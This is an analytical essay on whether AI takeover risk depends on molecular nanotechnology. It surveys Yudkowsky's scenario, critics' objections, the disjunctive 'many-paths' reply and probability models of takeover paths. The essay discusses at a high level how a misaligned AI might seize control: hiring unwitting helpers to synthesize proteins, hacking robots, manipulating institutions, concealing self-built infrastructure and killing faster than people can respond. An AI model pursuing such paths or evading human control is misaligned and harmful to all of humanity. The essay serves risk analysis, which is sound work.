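# Would AI takeover risk survive the refutation of nanotechnology? The many-paths reply and its critics

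## The nanotechnology scenario, the objections to it and the reply

AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which artificial intelligence systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not they kill anyone. People debate why an AI would want such control, and how software running in data centers could overpower eight billion people who own the data centers, the power stations and the weapons. For about twenty years, the best-known answer to the second question has been molecular nanotechnology, which refers to hypothetical machines that build objects with atomic precision and can copy themselves.

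Many scientists do not find the nanotechnology scenario credible, and some people dismiss the whole worry about AI takeover along with it. Those who hold the worry tend to respond that nanotechnology was only an example, and that refuting one path (a particular set of means for takeover) leaves the risk largely intact because other paths remain. This response is the many-paths reply.

### Three outcomes

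People who argue about takeover often conflate three outcomes: humans lose control, most humans die, and all humans die. The first can happen without the others, because AI systems that made every important decision would have taken over even if people lived on in comfort.

Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), gave rough estimates of how many people a takeover would kill. He counts a case as a takeover only if AIs that act egregiously against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. Given such a takeover, he guesses that about half of living people die in expectation and that the chance of literal extinction is about 25%. Extinction accounts for about half of the expected deaths, and the rest come from the remaining 75% of cases, in which he expects about 35% of people to die. He puts extinction well short of certain because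 keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, so even a faint preference for human survival might be enough for the AI to spare them.

Others think the faint preference is unlikely. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes could not put its probability above 10 to 15%. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that the most likely result of rushing into smarter-than-human AI is that it consumes the Earth for resources and wipes out humanity in the process (*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*).

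None of these numbers rests on much evidence, and Greenblatt describes his own notes as low-effort and very speculative. The distinction between outcomes matters more than the figures, because a technical objection can apply to one outcome and not another. For example, showing that no AI could kill everyone at once would not change the risk of losing control.

### The scenario and its "lower bound"

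Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the field of AI alignment, has long told versions of the nanotechnology story. In Yudkowsky (2008), a chapter for the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he imagined a fast AI having its first nanomachines about a week after it first solved the protein folding problem (working out a protein's shape from the sequence of its parts). He stressed that this was merely a plan he had come up with himself. An AI thinking a million times faster than a person would have the equivalent of 19,500 years in that week to find a better one.

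Most critics attack the version in Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), where AGI means artificial general intelligence. In this scenario, an AI gains access to the internet, designs proteins, and orders them from commercial laboratories that make proteins to specification. It then pays or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is behind the request to mix what arrives. The proteins assemble themselves into a crude molecular-scale factory, which builds more advanced machines that Yudkowsky calls "diamondoid bacteria". These copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread around the world unnoticed, and kill everyone at the same moment.

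This scenario differs from an ordinary disaster story in two ways. The AI does all the important work by in-silico design, which means designing a physical thing by computation, without experiments along the way. It also needs human help only once, briefly, from people who do not know what they are helping with.

Yudkowsky calls the nanotechnology scenario his "lower-bound model", a term readers have often misunderstood. It is partly a claim about physics. In his MIT thesis and his book *Nanosystems*, the engineer Eric Drexler calculated what rigid molecular machines could do if anyone managed to build them, and Yudkowsky treats those calculations as a minimum for what physics allows. In a 2023 exchange under *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, by titotal (the pen name of a computational physicist), Yudkowsky wrote that there is a level of molecular machinery above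 biology, far superior in strength and energy density, and that this "sets a lower bound" on how an uncaring and very smart entity could kill people.

Let F be the set of plans that an AI could carry out, and let v(p) be how well plan p serves its purposes. The value of the AI's best plan is the maximum of v(p) over F, which is at least as large as the value of any plan in F. So a person who can name one good plan has shown that the AI can do at least that well, without having to guess what it would choose. This inference works only if the named plan belongs to F. If nanotechnology proves infeasible, the plan that uses it no longer gives a lower bound, but this doesn't show whether or how far the maximum falls. The new lower bound is the value of the best remaining plan that somebody can show is feasible.

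Even the claim that physics allows machines far better than biological ones is in dispute. Yudkowsky argues that a structure fails at its weakest joint, and that weak forces hold proteins in their folded shape, whereas strong bonds run all the way through diamond. In his view, evolution never found the stronger designs because it moves by small mutations, each of which has to be useful on its own. titotal answered that strong bonds also run along the backbone of every protein, and that enzymes do remarkable things because they are flexible, which diamond is not. *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, another reply to the same comment, pointed out that "strength" covers several properties and that a large diamond crystal resists impact less well than some materials made of protein. If these critics are right, designed machines might improve on bacteria in some respects but not in all.

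### What the laboratory record shows

There is no scientific literature on "diamondoid bacteria". The closest research topic is diamond mechanosynthesis, the attempt to build diamond-like structures by pushing individual atoms into place with a mechanical tool. In 2023 titotal reviewed that research.

The Nanofactory Collaboration, led by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, took up the problem in the early 2000s. The group planned to place atoms, then assemble complex structures, then run many assemblers in parallel, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. They hoped to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Almost everyone involved worked on theory. One representative paper simulated a tool tip that deposits a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Lowering the tip was easy because the energy fell by about 3 electronvolts when the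 pair bonded to the surface. Lifting it was harder because the tip had to climb a barrier of about 5 electronvolts, and the energy was lower if the carbon came away with the tip. In the simulations, a germanium tip failed to deposit the carbon four times out of five, and a silicon tip failed every time. A later paper by the group reported that the germanium tip succeeded every time in a more advanced simulation, which titotal found hard to believe. The tips also tended to fuse with one another or to strip hydrogen from their neighbors.

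The one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, began in 2008 and gave up on diamond after ten months, having produced only a few blurred images of the surface. Without a clear image, researchers cannot tell whether an atom has landed. The team had more success with silicon, building a tiny mechanical switch. Moriarty told titotal in 2023 that nobody had yet assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe, 33 years after IBM researchers first moved single atoms. titotal guessed that, at the current rate of research, Drexler's kind of nanotechnology is at least 60 years away, if it comes at all. The other side has a poor forecasting record. In 1999, Yudkowsky expected this nanotechnology no later than 2010.

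If this objection is correct, an AI will not inherit a nearly finished nanofactory from human science, and diamond is probably the wrong material for one. The objection is weaker evidence about what a very large number of very capable AIs could do. One commenter who raised this with titotal estimated a 50% chance that a million superintelligences would produce some powerful nanofactory within a few years, but only a 5% chance of one made of diamondoid. titotal gave diamondoid between 0 and 10% even on generous assumptions, yet was more than 95% confident that some self-replicating thing more impressive than bacteria is possible in principle. Both called their numbers guesses. They disagreed mostly about the pace of experiments. titotal argued that an AI working in secret would be limited to human speed if it employed people in a laboratory, and that if it wanted an automated laboratory, people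 would have to build that first.

### Trial and error

That dilemma is central to a more general objection, which would apply to any new material. *Contra EY* (2022), published a week after *AGI Ruin*, argued that the scenario rests on an unstated assumption that the AI gets everything right without the repeated failures every human inventor has gone through. To estimate how much time those failures take, it listed technologies that started from almost nothing. The Wright brothers needed four years to build a working airplane, and mass production took another 23. Messenger RNA vaccines took 36 years from the first laboratory synthesis to mass manufacture, and submarines took 63 from a proof of concept to the sinking of a warship. An AI might think far better than any of these inventors, but it would depend on people for physical work until it had built its new machines. The essay concluded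 that an AI would need at least 30 years to become independent of people.

The examples are good evidence that new machines need experiments, but weak evidence that those experiments must take 30 years. A commenter on the essay observed that such intervals include long stretches when hardly anyone was working on the problem, or when another field had yet to supply a necessary material. The intervals therefore don't show how long the inventions had to take. An AI with money and many cooperating laboratories could make its failed attempts in parallel rather than one after another.

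*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* (2023) makes the same case without the historical averages. An experienced engineer can expect a complicated new circuit board to work the first time, because every chip on it has a precise, well-tested specification. No such specifications exist for nanomachine parts, so someone would have to measure how the parts behave and affect one another. An AI could not learn this from unrelated experiments, because most of what it needs to know is specific to nanomachines. It would therefore need good laboratories, detailed reports of failed prototypes, and people to run the laboratories and produce the reports.

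Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this style of reasoning would have given a wrong forecast before. He recalled that people told him in 2008 that even a superintelligence could not solve protein folding, although he had claimed only that it could solve special cases chosen for being easy to predict. Then in 2020 AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program far short of general intelligence, predicted the structures of natural proteins with high accuracy. The precedent is a reason to be suspicious of confident claims about what computation cannot do, but its relevance is limited. AlphaFold learned from a large database of structures that biologists had spent decades measuring, and no such database exists for machines that nobody has built. *Contra EY* added that the program gave a single stable shape per protein and could not handle complexes of several proteins or the small molecules that bind to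 them. That objection is now partly outdated, because DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 did much to close the gap in 2024.

If the trial-and-error objection is right, an AI that wanted nanotechnology would depend on skilled people for years, and they would have a chance to notice what they were building. *Making Nanobots* treats this delay as what matters, because researchers could use it to study and correct AI systems more capable than themselves. But the objection does not show that the machines would never be built. *Contra EY* expects Yudkowsky's predictions to come true in the long run, and *Making Nanobots* lists developments that would shorten the delay, including flexible automated factories and humanoid robots.

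### Computing instead of experimenting

An AI could avoid the need for experiments if it could simulate them all, and physicists do know the relevant laws, but applying them takes a great deal of computing. For the most accurate methods in common use for molecules, the computing required grows with roughly the seventh power of the size of the system, so a system ten times larger takes ten million times as long. Faster approximations grow with the third or fourth power, so the same increase in size takes a thousand or ten thousand times as long, but their errors can exceed the energy differences that decide whether a reaction goes the right way. For the germanium tip, the difference between leaving the carbon behind and tearing it off again was only about one electronvolt, and two simulations by the same group gave opposite answers.

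Errors also compound in a complex design. If a machine depends on 100 independent predictions and each is 99% reliable, the chance that all of them are correct is about 37%. With 1,000 such predictions, the chance is less than one in 20,000.

Those who think a superintelligence could develop nanotechnology anyway reasonably argue that a designer can choose which molecules to work with, while hardness results describe the worst case or an arbitrary case. A program that can predict only one candidate molecule in a hundred is still useful if the ones it can predict include enough interesting shapes, because the designer can ignore the rest. Long before anyone could calculate the stresses in a bridge, engineers built sound ones by using more material than they needed. An AI could likewise prefer parts that behave predictably and add redundancy, which breaks the assumption behind the compounding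 figures above.

It is unclear how much this recovers. Redundancy protects against known types of error, but a first attempt at a new kind of machine is where unknown types appear. If the objection about computation succeeds, it rules out the one-week story. The AI would then need laboratory experiments, and the argument about trial and error would apply. The objection would not rule out nanotechnology developed with experiments, and a modest number of well-chosen experiments might achieve a lot.

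The question remains open largely because few people have worked on it. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026) observed that forecasters had thought hard about how capable AI might become but had barely considered how difficult particular technologies are. It quoted the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expected a large population of superhuman AIs to reach molecular nanotechnology, or technologies like it, a year or two into the process. It proposed testing such claims by defining the technology precisely, making an explicit assumption about the AIs, such as a billion workers at the level of top human experts, and then estimating the time required. The only public example it could name of such a study was about solar power.

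### The many-paths reply

The reply is older than most of these objections, and an early statement of it came from a skeptic about nanotechnology. In 2013 a doctoral student in computational materials science, writing as leplen, posted *For FAI* on the discussion site LessWrong. (FAI means "friendly AI", an older name for AI that reliably acts in human interests.) leplen compared building with atoms to making chosen Lego structures by shaking a bin of bricks while blindfolded, and complained that talk of nanobots made the case for AI risk sound like bad science fiction. But leplen still accepted the risk, arguing that a smarter-than-human AI could take control by "less magical means", such as manipulating people, rigging elections, making friends and killing its enemies. leplen considered nanotechnology an unnecessary detail that made the story less probable, as each added detail does.

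Several participants accepted the advice and drew a further conclusion from it. One had always read Yudkowsky as claiming that an AI would invent some powerful technology or use an existing one in a new way. There were a dozen such options, "MNT is just one example" (the letters stand for molecular nanotechnology), and with so many the probability that at least one would work was "pretty high". Another said that the nanotechnology story was a burden on the argument only to the extent that "nanotechnology, or something similarly powerful" was a burden, which is a much lighter one. Here the reply already has its full form. It is a disjunctive argument, one whose conclusion holds if at least one of several possibilities holds:

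- A takeover needs only one path that works.
- Nanotechnology is one path among several.
- So a refutation of nanotechnology leaves the risk of takeover largely intact.

The word "largely" implies a quantity that nobody in the thread tried to calculate. One exchange showed why somebody should. A participant defended the wild idea that an AI might turn a spinning hard drive into a device for subatomic engineering, arguing that at least one of thousands of equally absurd ideas was probably feasible. Another replied that this was like planning one's finances around buying a great many lottery tickets.

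Later versions differ mainly in which paths they offer. Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI could defeat all of us combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes, set aside the "standard" argument and made a case that relied on neither superintelligence nor new technology. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* attacked the nanotechnology path but conceded that AIs "don't need nanobots to take control of humans and human institutions", since they could use people against each other. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* (2023) proposed a slower route that starts with taking over a single country. A comment under *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* put the point most bluntly: "The AI x-risk thesis doesn't require nanotech." (The term "x-risk", for existential risk, covers human extinction and the permanent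 loss of humanity's prospects.) The commenter called takeover a highly disjunctive claim, meaning that any one of many paths would be enough to make it true. One example was a hidden AI that hacks household and industrial robots once they are everywhere.

The same commenter, however, thought Yudkowsky had brought up nanotechnology to show that an AI could build its own self-sustaining infrastructure faster than people expect and by methods they had not considered. Robots that people must first manufacture and buy over many years do not show that. Another participant replied that the story of sudden takeover centers on the claim that an AI could quickly get around the giant supply chains behind computer chips, and that this was the claim skeptics wanted evidence for. So it matters whether the substitute paths would also let an AI build its own infrastructure that quickly, or would only lead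 to a different outcome that is also called takeover.

The participant also asked which future observations the commenter's view of the world would make really unlikely. A critic who spends months on tool tips and energy barriers, and then hears that nanotechnology was just an example, may fairly ask whether any finding, or any set of findings, about robots, hired workers or any path proposed after them would count against the whole argument.

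## What refuting one path does to the total risk

The risk that remains after one path is refuted depends on how likely the other paths are, whether the paths tend to succeed in the same circumstances, and whether the objection also weakens the case for the others. Writing the many-paths reply as a formula makes these questions easier to separate.

### The reply as a formula

Let T be the claim that an AI takeover happens. Let C be the claim that all the shared premises hold, where a shared premise is a condition that every path needs. The usual ones are that somebody builds an AI that can plan well enough to attempt a takeover, that the AI wants to attempt it, and that nobody shuts it down beforehand. Let P1, P2 and so on up to Pn be the claims that particular paths would work for such an AI. Then:

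T = C and (P1 or P2 or ... or Pn)

If P1 is nanotechnology, the reply has four premises:

1. C is likely enough to worry about.
2. Given C, one working path is enough for a takeover.
3. Some paths other than P1 have a real chance of working.
4. Refuting P1 does not make the other paths much less likely.

The second premise is nearly true by definition, provided the AI can tell which path works. Defenders mostly argue for the third premise, by adding paths to the list. They usually leave the fourth unstated, although the details of a technical objection matter most for that premise.

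The chance of T is the chance of C multiplied by the chance that at least one path works given C. The second factor cannot exceed 1, so T cannot be likelier than C. Suppose there is a 10% chance that anyone builds an AI that wants to take over, can plan well enough to try and escapes being shut down. Then the chance of a takeover is at most 10%, however many paths there are. People who call takeover a highly disjunctive claim are describing only the second factor.

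Kaj Sotala set out many such alternatives in a 2018 book chapter, which later appeared in Polish as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (2024). He was answering critics who reject one premise of one scenario and then discard the whole analysis. He observed that most arguments for AI risk combine a capability claim (an AI could become able to do serious harm) with a value claim (it might act on values that conflict with human ones). He started from Barrett and Baum's fault tree for AI catastrophe, a diagram of what has to go wrong for one to happen. Sotala worked out several ways the capability claim could come true and mostly set the value claim aside, though catastrophe in the tree requires both.

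In an earlier blog post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala wrote that blocking one pathway is not enough, because people would have to deal with all of them. That is true if the paths are blocked one at a time, but making C false, for instance by building only AIs that do not want control, blocks them all at once.

The limit set by C holds only for conditions that every path needs. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives the example of a disaster that happens if two conditions hold together or if a third holds alone. One of Sotala's scenarios might work like the third condition. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* describes companies, governments and individuals handing one function after another to AI systems because they benefit from doing so, until the systems make all the decisions. No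 AI has to plan a takeover for this to happen. Anyone who counts it as a takeover has to remove "an AI that wants to attempt it" from C or add a separate term to the formula.

### Three arguments called disjunctive

Writers on AI risk use the word "disjunctive" for at least three arguments. Only one of them, the argument about technologies, directly answers a critic of nanotechnology. According to that argument, an AI that cannot build nanomachines might use robots, hired workers or existing weapons instead.

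Rob Bensinger made a different argument in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares also work. He argued that an AI that could do science at all would quickly outdo human scientists, because any one of several advantages would be enough. He listed speed, mathematical ability, the option of running on more hardware, and skill at improving that hardware. If he is right, C becomes more likely, and so do several of the paths, since a faster thinker is presumably a better hacker and negotiator. But none of these advantages is itself a path, because an AI with all four could still need physical means, such as a factory, to take over.

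Sotala's chapter comes closer to connecting advantages with paths. He argued that an AI need not be better than people at everything, because a few "crucial capabilities" might be enough, and he discussed social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. How good the AI would have to be at any of these depends on the defenses at the time. The chapter also covers several ways for an AI to become powerful and gain freedom of action. Its creators might release it for profit, out of conviction or in desperation, or it might stay officially confined while a company follows its advice on everything. These alternatives mostly make C more likely. They help against a critic who says that no AI would ever get out of the laboratory, but not against one who says that an AI at large could not build anything.

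The third argument lists ways of failing to prevent disaster. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, because so many things have to go right for people to survive. At least one leading organization needs enough time to align its system before others deploy theirs. Researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. Managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and the team must not leak its methods. If survival requires all of these, failing at any one is enough for disaster.

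Such a failure, though, produces a misaligned AI at large. Whether that AI could then defeat humanity is a further question, and titotal complained in the comments that Soares had put the probability near 100% without stating it as a premise. Bensinger replied that human scientific ability is an accident of evolution, that the average person cannot multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head in under a second, and that Go programs went from their first win against a professional to being unbeatable in about a year. He conceded that the Go example proves nothing about sciences that depend on physical data. These are all reasons to expect the AI to have large advantages, but the question was about the paths by which it could win. Refuting nanotechnology doesn't affect Soares's list, but only because nothing on the list concerns how the AI would win.

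Soares also addressed the objection that he was multiplying the chances of events that are not independent. He agreed that they are correlated, mainly through humanity's general competence, and that survival is therefore more likely than the product of the separate chances, but he thinks that competence is low. Bensinger added that a disjunctive argument does not establish a high risk by itself. He gave the example of NASA, which usually launches rockets successfully even though many things have to go right at once.

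### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known conjunctive treatment of the same risk is a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. It has six premises about the years up to 2070, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AIs that plan, understand power, and beat the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy | 65% |
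| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such AIs without a tendency to seek power than to build ones that have it but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

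Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for each premise gives about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new probabilities for each premise in that update.

The first four premises roughly correspond to C and the fifth to the whole bracket of paths, though the match is imperfect because an AI needs some working means to do a trillion dollars of damage. On the 2021 figures, the first four multiply to about 13.5%, and the fifth, at 40%, brings the chance of disempowerment to 5.4%. Even if the first four premises guaranteed a takeover, the chance of one would rise only to 13.5%. A refutation of nanotechnology would change only the 40%.

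Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, called Carlsmith's 5% estimate much too low. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objected to the argument's structure, which treats catastrophe as the thing to be explained, when one could equally ask what it would take to reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. The reviewer suspected that this framing leads people to underestimate the risk. Carlsmith accepted that his figure is a lower bound for the scenarios he had in mind, since a system that lacks one of his listed properties might still seek power.

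Both approaches are legitimate ways of describing the same event. Soares breaks it down into what has to go right before anyone loses control, and Carlsmith into what has to go wrong. Neither assigns a probability to each means of takeover, which we would need to say how much of the risk depends on nanotechnology.

### A worked example

Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a lack of step-by-step accounts of how AI systems could get from their present abilities to causing a catastrophe. The numbers below are therefore invented, and serve only to show how refuting one path changes the total risk.

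Suppose C holds and there are four paths. Nanotechnology has a 0.3 chance of working, robots 0.2, hired labor and institutions 0.2, and existing weapons and computer networks 0.1. If the paths are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.40, so the chance that at least one works is about 0.60. Without nanotechnology, the chance that the other three all fail is about 0.58, so the chance that at least one works falls to about 0.42.

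The difference is about 0.17, which is the chance that nanotechnology works and every other path fails. In general, ruling out a path lowers the total risk by the chance that it would have been the only one to work, as long as the other chances stay the same. The effect of a refutation therefore depends on what else a person believes. Someone who gave nanotechnology 0.9 and each of the other paths 0.05 would have to lower their total from 0.91 to 0.14, and the many-paths reply would not help them. Someone who thought that hired labor would almost certainly work would hardly have to change their total.

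If the objection to nanotechnology is also a reason to doubt the other paths, and halves the chance of each, the total falls to 0.23, well under half of what it was.

The paths are also unlikely to be independent, because the AI's capability, how closely people watch it and how quickly governments react would affect its chances on every path. In the extreme case, a path works only in situations where every likelier path also works. For example, if the situations in which C holds are ranked from best to worst for the AI, nanotechnology might work in the best 30%, robots and hired labor each in the best 20%, and weapons in the best 10%. The total is then the largest single chance, which is 0.3 with nanotechnology and 0.2 without it. Adding another path doesn't raise the total unless that path is likelier to work than the best one already on the list.

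| Assumption | With nanotechnology | Without it | Share of risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent paths | 0.60 | 0.42 | 71% |
| Independent paths, and the objection halves the other three | 0.60 | 0.23 | 39% |
| Paths succeed only in the same circumstances | 0.30 | 0.20 | 67% |

In the last row, the remaining risk depends on why nanotechnology is ruled out. The figure of 0.20 applies if the reason is some fact about chemistry, which has no bearing on how favorable the situation is for the AI. If we instead learn that nanotechnology would fail because the situation is not among the best 30%, then it is not among the best 20% or 10% either, and the total risk is zero.

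Some paths may also be more likely to work where others are less likely to. For example, an AI has more machines to seize in a heavily automated economy and more reason to hire people in one that runs on human work. If no two paths ever worked in the same situation, the total risk would be the sum of their chances, which is 0.8 with nanotechnology and 0.5 without it. Assuming independence therefore gives a total between the extremes, but shared causes such as the AI's ability and human vigilance seem to me to have a larger effect, and they make the total lower than independence implies.

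Another reason to treat 0.60 as generous is that it is the chance that some path would work, and an AI would still have to pick that path. If it gets one attempt and knows only the probabilities, it will choose nanotechnology and succeed 30% of the time. With nanotechnology ruled out, it will succeed 20% of the time. Carlsmith expects that a serious failed attempt would lead people to recall products, pass laws and perhaps ban some automated systems, which would make a second attempt harder. But a capable AI might learn which path works before it commits to one, and much of the early preparation, such as acquiring money and computing power, would serve any path. Several AIs might also try different paths.

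These totals all assume C. If the chance of C is one half, every figure in the table halves except the shares in the last column, which stay the same.

### Which paths each objection affects

Objections to the nanotechnology scenario differ in how many other paths to AI takeover they also weaken, and that number can matter more to the total risk than how thoroughly they refute nanotechnology.

The claim that physics forbids self-replicating molecular machines is the narrowest. If it were true, P1 would be false and the other paths would be about as likely as before, so the example's total would fall from 0.60 to 0.42. The many-paths reply works best against this claim, but few of the critics make it, and at least one, titotal, rejects it.

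The objection that nobody can design such machines by computation alone weakens the nanotechnology path less, because an AI could still develop the technology through experiments. It also applies to inventing a new pathogen or a new kind of weapon without testing it, since simulations would be too slow or too inaccurate for those as well. Hiring people, stealing money and breaking into computers require no such simulations. If this objection halved the probability of the nanotechnology path and didn't change the others, the total risk would be 0.51.

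A more general version of the objection is that any new hardware needs trial and error. That would affect nanotechnology, new weapons, new chip factories and new kinds of robots. The need for physical work affects several of the eleven factors that Carlsmith discusses as relevant to whether an AI could gain power. Developing technology can require laboratories, workers and experiments. An AI's efforts to improve its own abilities may have to wait for real-world feedback, and semiconductor plants cost billions of dollars. Building on this scale is also hard to keep secret. The objection is much weaker against hacking, persuasion or the use of machines that people have already built and tested. Halving the chances of success through nanotechnology and through robots would bring the total risk to 0.45. But trial and error mainly causes delay, and how far a delay lowers the chance of success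 depends on what people do with the extra time.

The broadest objection is that, beyond some point, being smarter does not help much, because results depend on data, resources and the cooperation of others. Carlsmith gives an example that points this way. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they have never controlled the fate of mice. If the objection is right, a very intelligent AI would be only somewhat better than people at designing machines, persuading others, breaking into computers and outwitting armies. If this halves the chance of every path, the total falls to 0.35, lower than the 0.42 that remains after a complete refutation of nanotechnology. And if planning a takeover worth attempting takes more intelligence than anyone can usefully build, the objection also lowers C.

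One route to takeover depends less than the others on high returns to intelligence. Karnofsky argued on Cold Takes that AIs with roughly human abilities could still be dangerous if they came to outnumber people and control more resources. A critic who wants to rule out such a takeover needs an argument about how many AIs there will be, what they will control and whether they will act together. Sotala makes the related point that a person of ordinary intelligence with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a world war. That would be a catastrophe, but it would not by itself give anyone control of what comes after.

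Showing that diamond is a poor building material gives little reason to lower the estimate of total risk, and defenders are right to say so. But if a critic argues that it is hard to do new things in the physical world, that objection counts against more than one path. Defenders who answer that nanotechnology was only an example still have to say which of their other examples avoid that difficulty.

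### How the length of a list affects judgment

People who try to estimate the total face two opposite biases. One makes long lists of paths look more convincing than they are. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler argued in *Support Theory* (1994) that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. "Unpacking" a description into its parts tends to raise the judged probability. For example, people judge death from "heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" more probable than death from "natural causes", although the two are the same.

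A possible explanation is that people take the list as a hint from the experimenter that those causes are common. Tversky and Koehler tested this by having people take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. People had no reason to take their own telephone number as a hint, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

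Support theory predicts that "an AI could take over with nanotechnology, robots, hired workers, stolen weapons or some other means" will seem likelier than "an AI could take over somehow", although the first claim only unpacks the second. Unpacking the alternative, by listing ways in which people might notice and stop an AI, should make takeover seem less likely. Idson, Krantz and colleagues later found, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, that judged probabilities for two exhaustive alternatives sometimes add up to less than 100% and sometimes to more, whereas support theory implies that they add up to exactly 100%. The effect of unpacking is thus a tendency and does not justify discounting risk estimates by a fixed amount.

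Small errors in the estimate for each path also add up to a large error in the total. If ten independent paths each have a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 18%. If someone estimates each at 5%, which hardly feels different, the total becomes 40%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes this problem and observes that people seldom calculate the total. They just call the case disjunctive, and the overestimate stays implicit. The participant in the 2013 thread who thought that a dozen options made the chance of success "pretty high" reasoned this way. The conclusion may still be right, since the bias arises only if the separate estimates are too high.

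The opposite bias comes from multiplying many stages. Yudkowsky named it in *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, using a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By the time Trump had passed four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky argued that people who make such estimates fail to imagine how much they would learn if the earlier stages succeeded. They also overlook other routes to the same result. Finally, they avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, so dividing an event into enough stages will make it look unlikely.

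Defenders of the many-paths reply accuse critics of nanotechnology of overlooking other routes, but this is an error only if those routes are likely enough to matter. Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and had left out the alternatives because he thought one path far more likely than any other. He also wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. A critic who thinks nanotechnology is the only path with much chance of succeeding can defend an estimate in the same way, and the two sides then have to argue about how likely the other paths are.

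The dialogue *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* turns the charge in its title against arguments such as Soares's. Suppose survival depends on 24 things, each with a 95% chance of going right. If they are independent, the chance that all go right is only 29%. To raise that to 90%, each would need a chance of about 99.6%, a figure most people would hesitate to assign. One character says a skeptic could have used the same reasoning to argue that no program would ever draw pleasing pictures, because it would have to get hands, birds, colors and composition right separately, but programs learned to do these things together. A commenter replied that multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, and that the mistakes are treating optional stages as necessary and failing to update on the earlier ones.

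The many-paths formula is open to both biases, because C is a chain of conditions and the bracket is a list, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel. To check the list, one can estimate the chance that any path works before listing the paths, then look for an explanation if the list gives a much higher figure. To check the chain, one can merge some stages and estimate again. Carlsmith did this in an appendix that restates his argument with fewer premises, but he doubted that it helped much, because he was already used to thinking in terms of six.

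## What a substitute for nanotechnology has to supply

Many of the proposed substitutes for nanotechnology would do only part of its work. A virus could kill people, but it could not do the other things nanotechnology was supposed to do, such as run a power station afterwards.

To compare paths, then, we need to know what each would let an AI do. Let R(O) be the set of functions an AI needs to bring about outcome O, and let S(P) be the set that path P supplies. P can replace nanotechnology in an argument for O only if S(P) contains everything in R(O). A path can pass this test for one outcome and fail it for another. Passing means that the path would be enough for the outcome if it worked, not that it is likely to work.

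### Five functions

The fullest list of functions is in the 2023 LessWrong post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*. It gives five reasons why nanotechnology would suit an AI that wanted to kill everyone and survive:

1. **Concealment.** Nobody would notice the machines until the final strike. People would see ordinary robot factories going up, and could attack before the AI had finished them.
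2. **Killing faster than humans can respond.** Anyone who survived the first blow would have time to retaliate.
3. **Independence from human labor.** An AI needs a constant supply of electricity and people do not, so an AI that relies on the grid is vulnerable to anyone who can destroy it.
4. **Quick construction.** The post allows a few weeks for laboratories to synthesize the necessary DNA and a few days for the first machines to copy themselves, which would give the first capable AI a large lead.
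5. **More computing power.** Molecular computers would outperform chips, so the first AI could pull ahead before others reached its level. With their own energy sources, they would also free it from a few data centers that people could bomb or switch off.

The post found only two other candidates that might come close to supplying all five. One is a world in which every household already owns a robot. The other is biotechnology that lets an AI program living organisms, but the post considered this a kind of nanotechnology and thought an AI could not move its own computations to it. A participant in the discussion of *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* similarly doubted that synthetic biology offers an obvious way to build graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, but was unwilling to rely on a smarter designer failing to find one. Brains prove that living matter can compute,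 but not that it can run an existing AI program.

Four of the five functions protect an AI against opposition, and to some extent they can substitute for one another. An AI can build slowly if nobody suspects it, and needs to hide only briefly if it builds very fast. If it has no serious rivals, it has less use for extra computing power. The fifth function, independence from human labor, is more basic, because an AI that has killed all its workers needs it even if nobody is left to oppose it.

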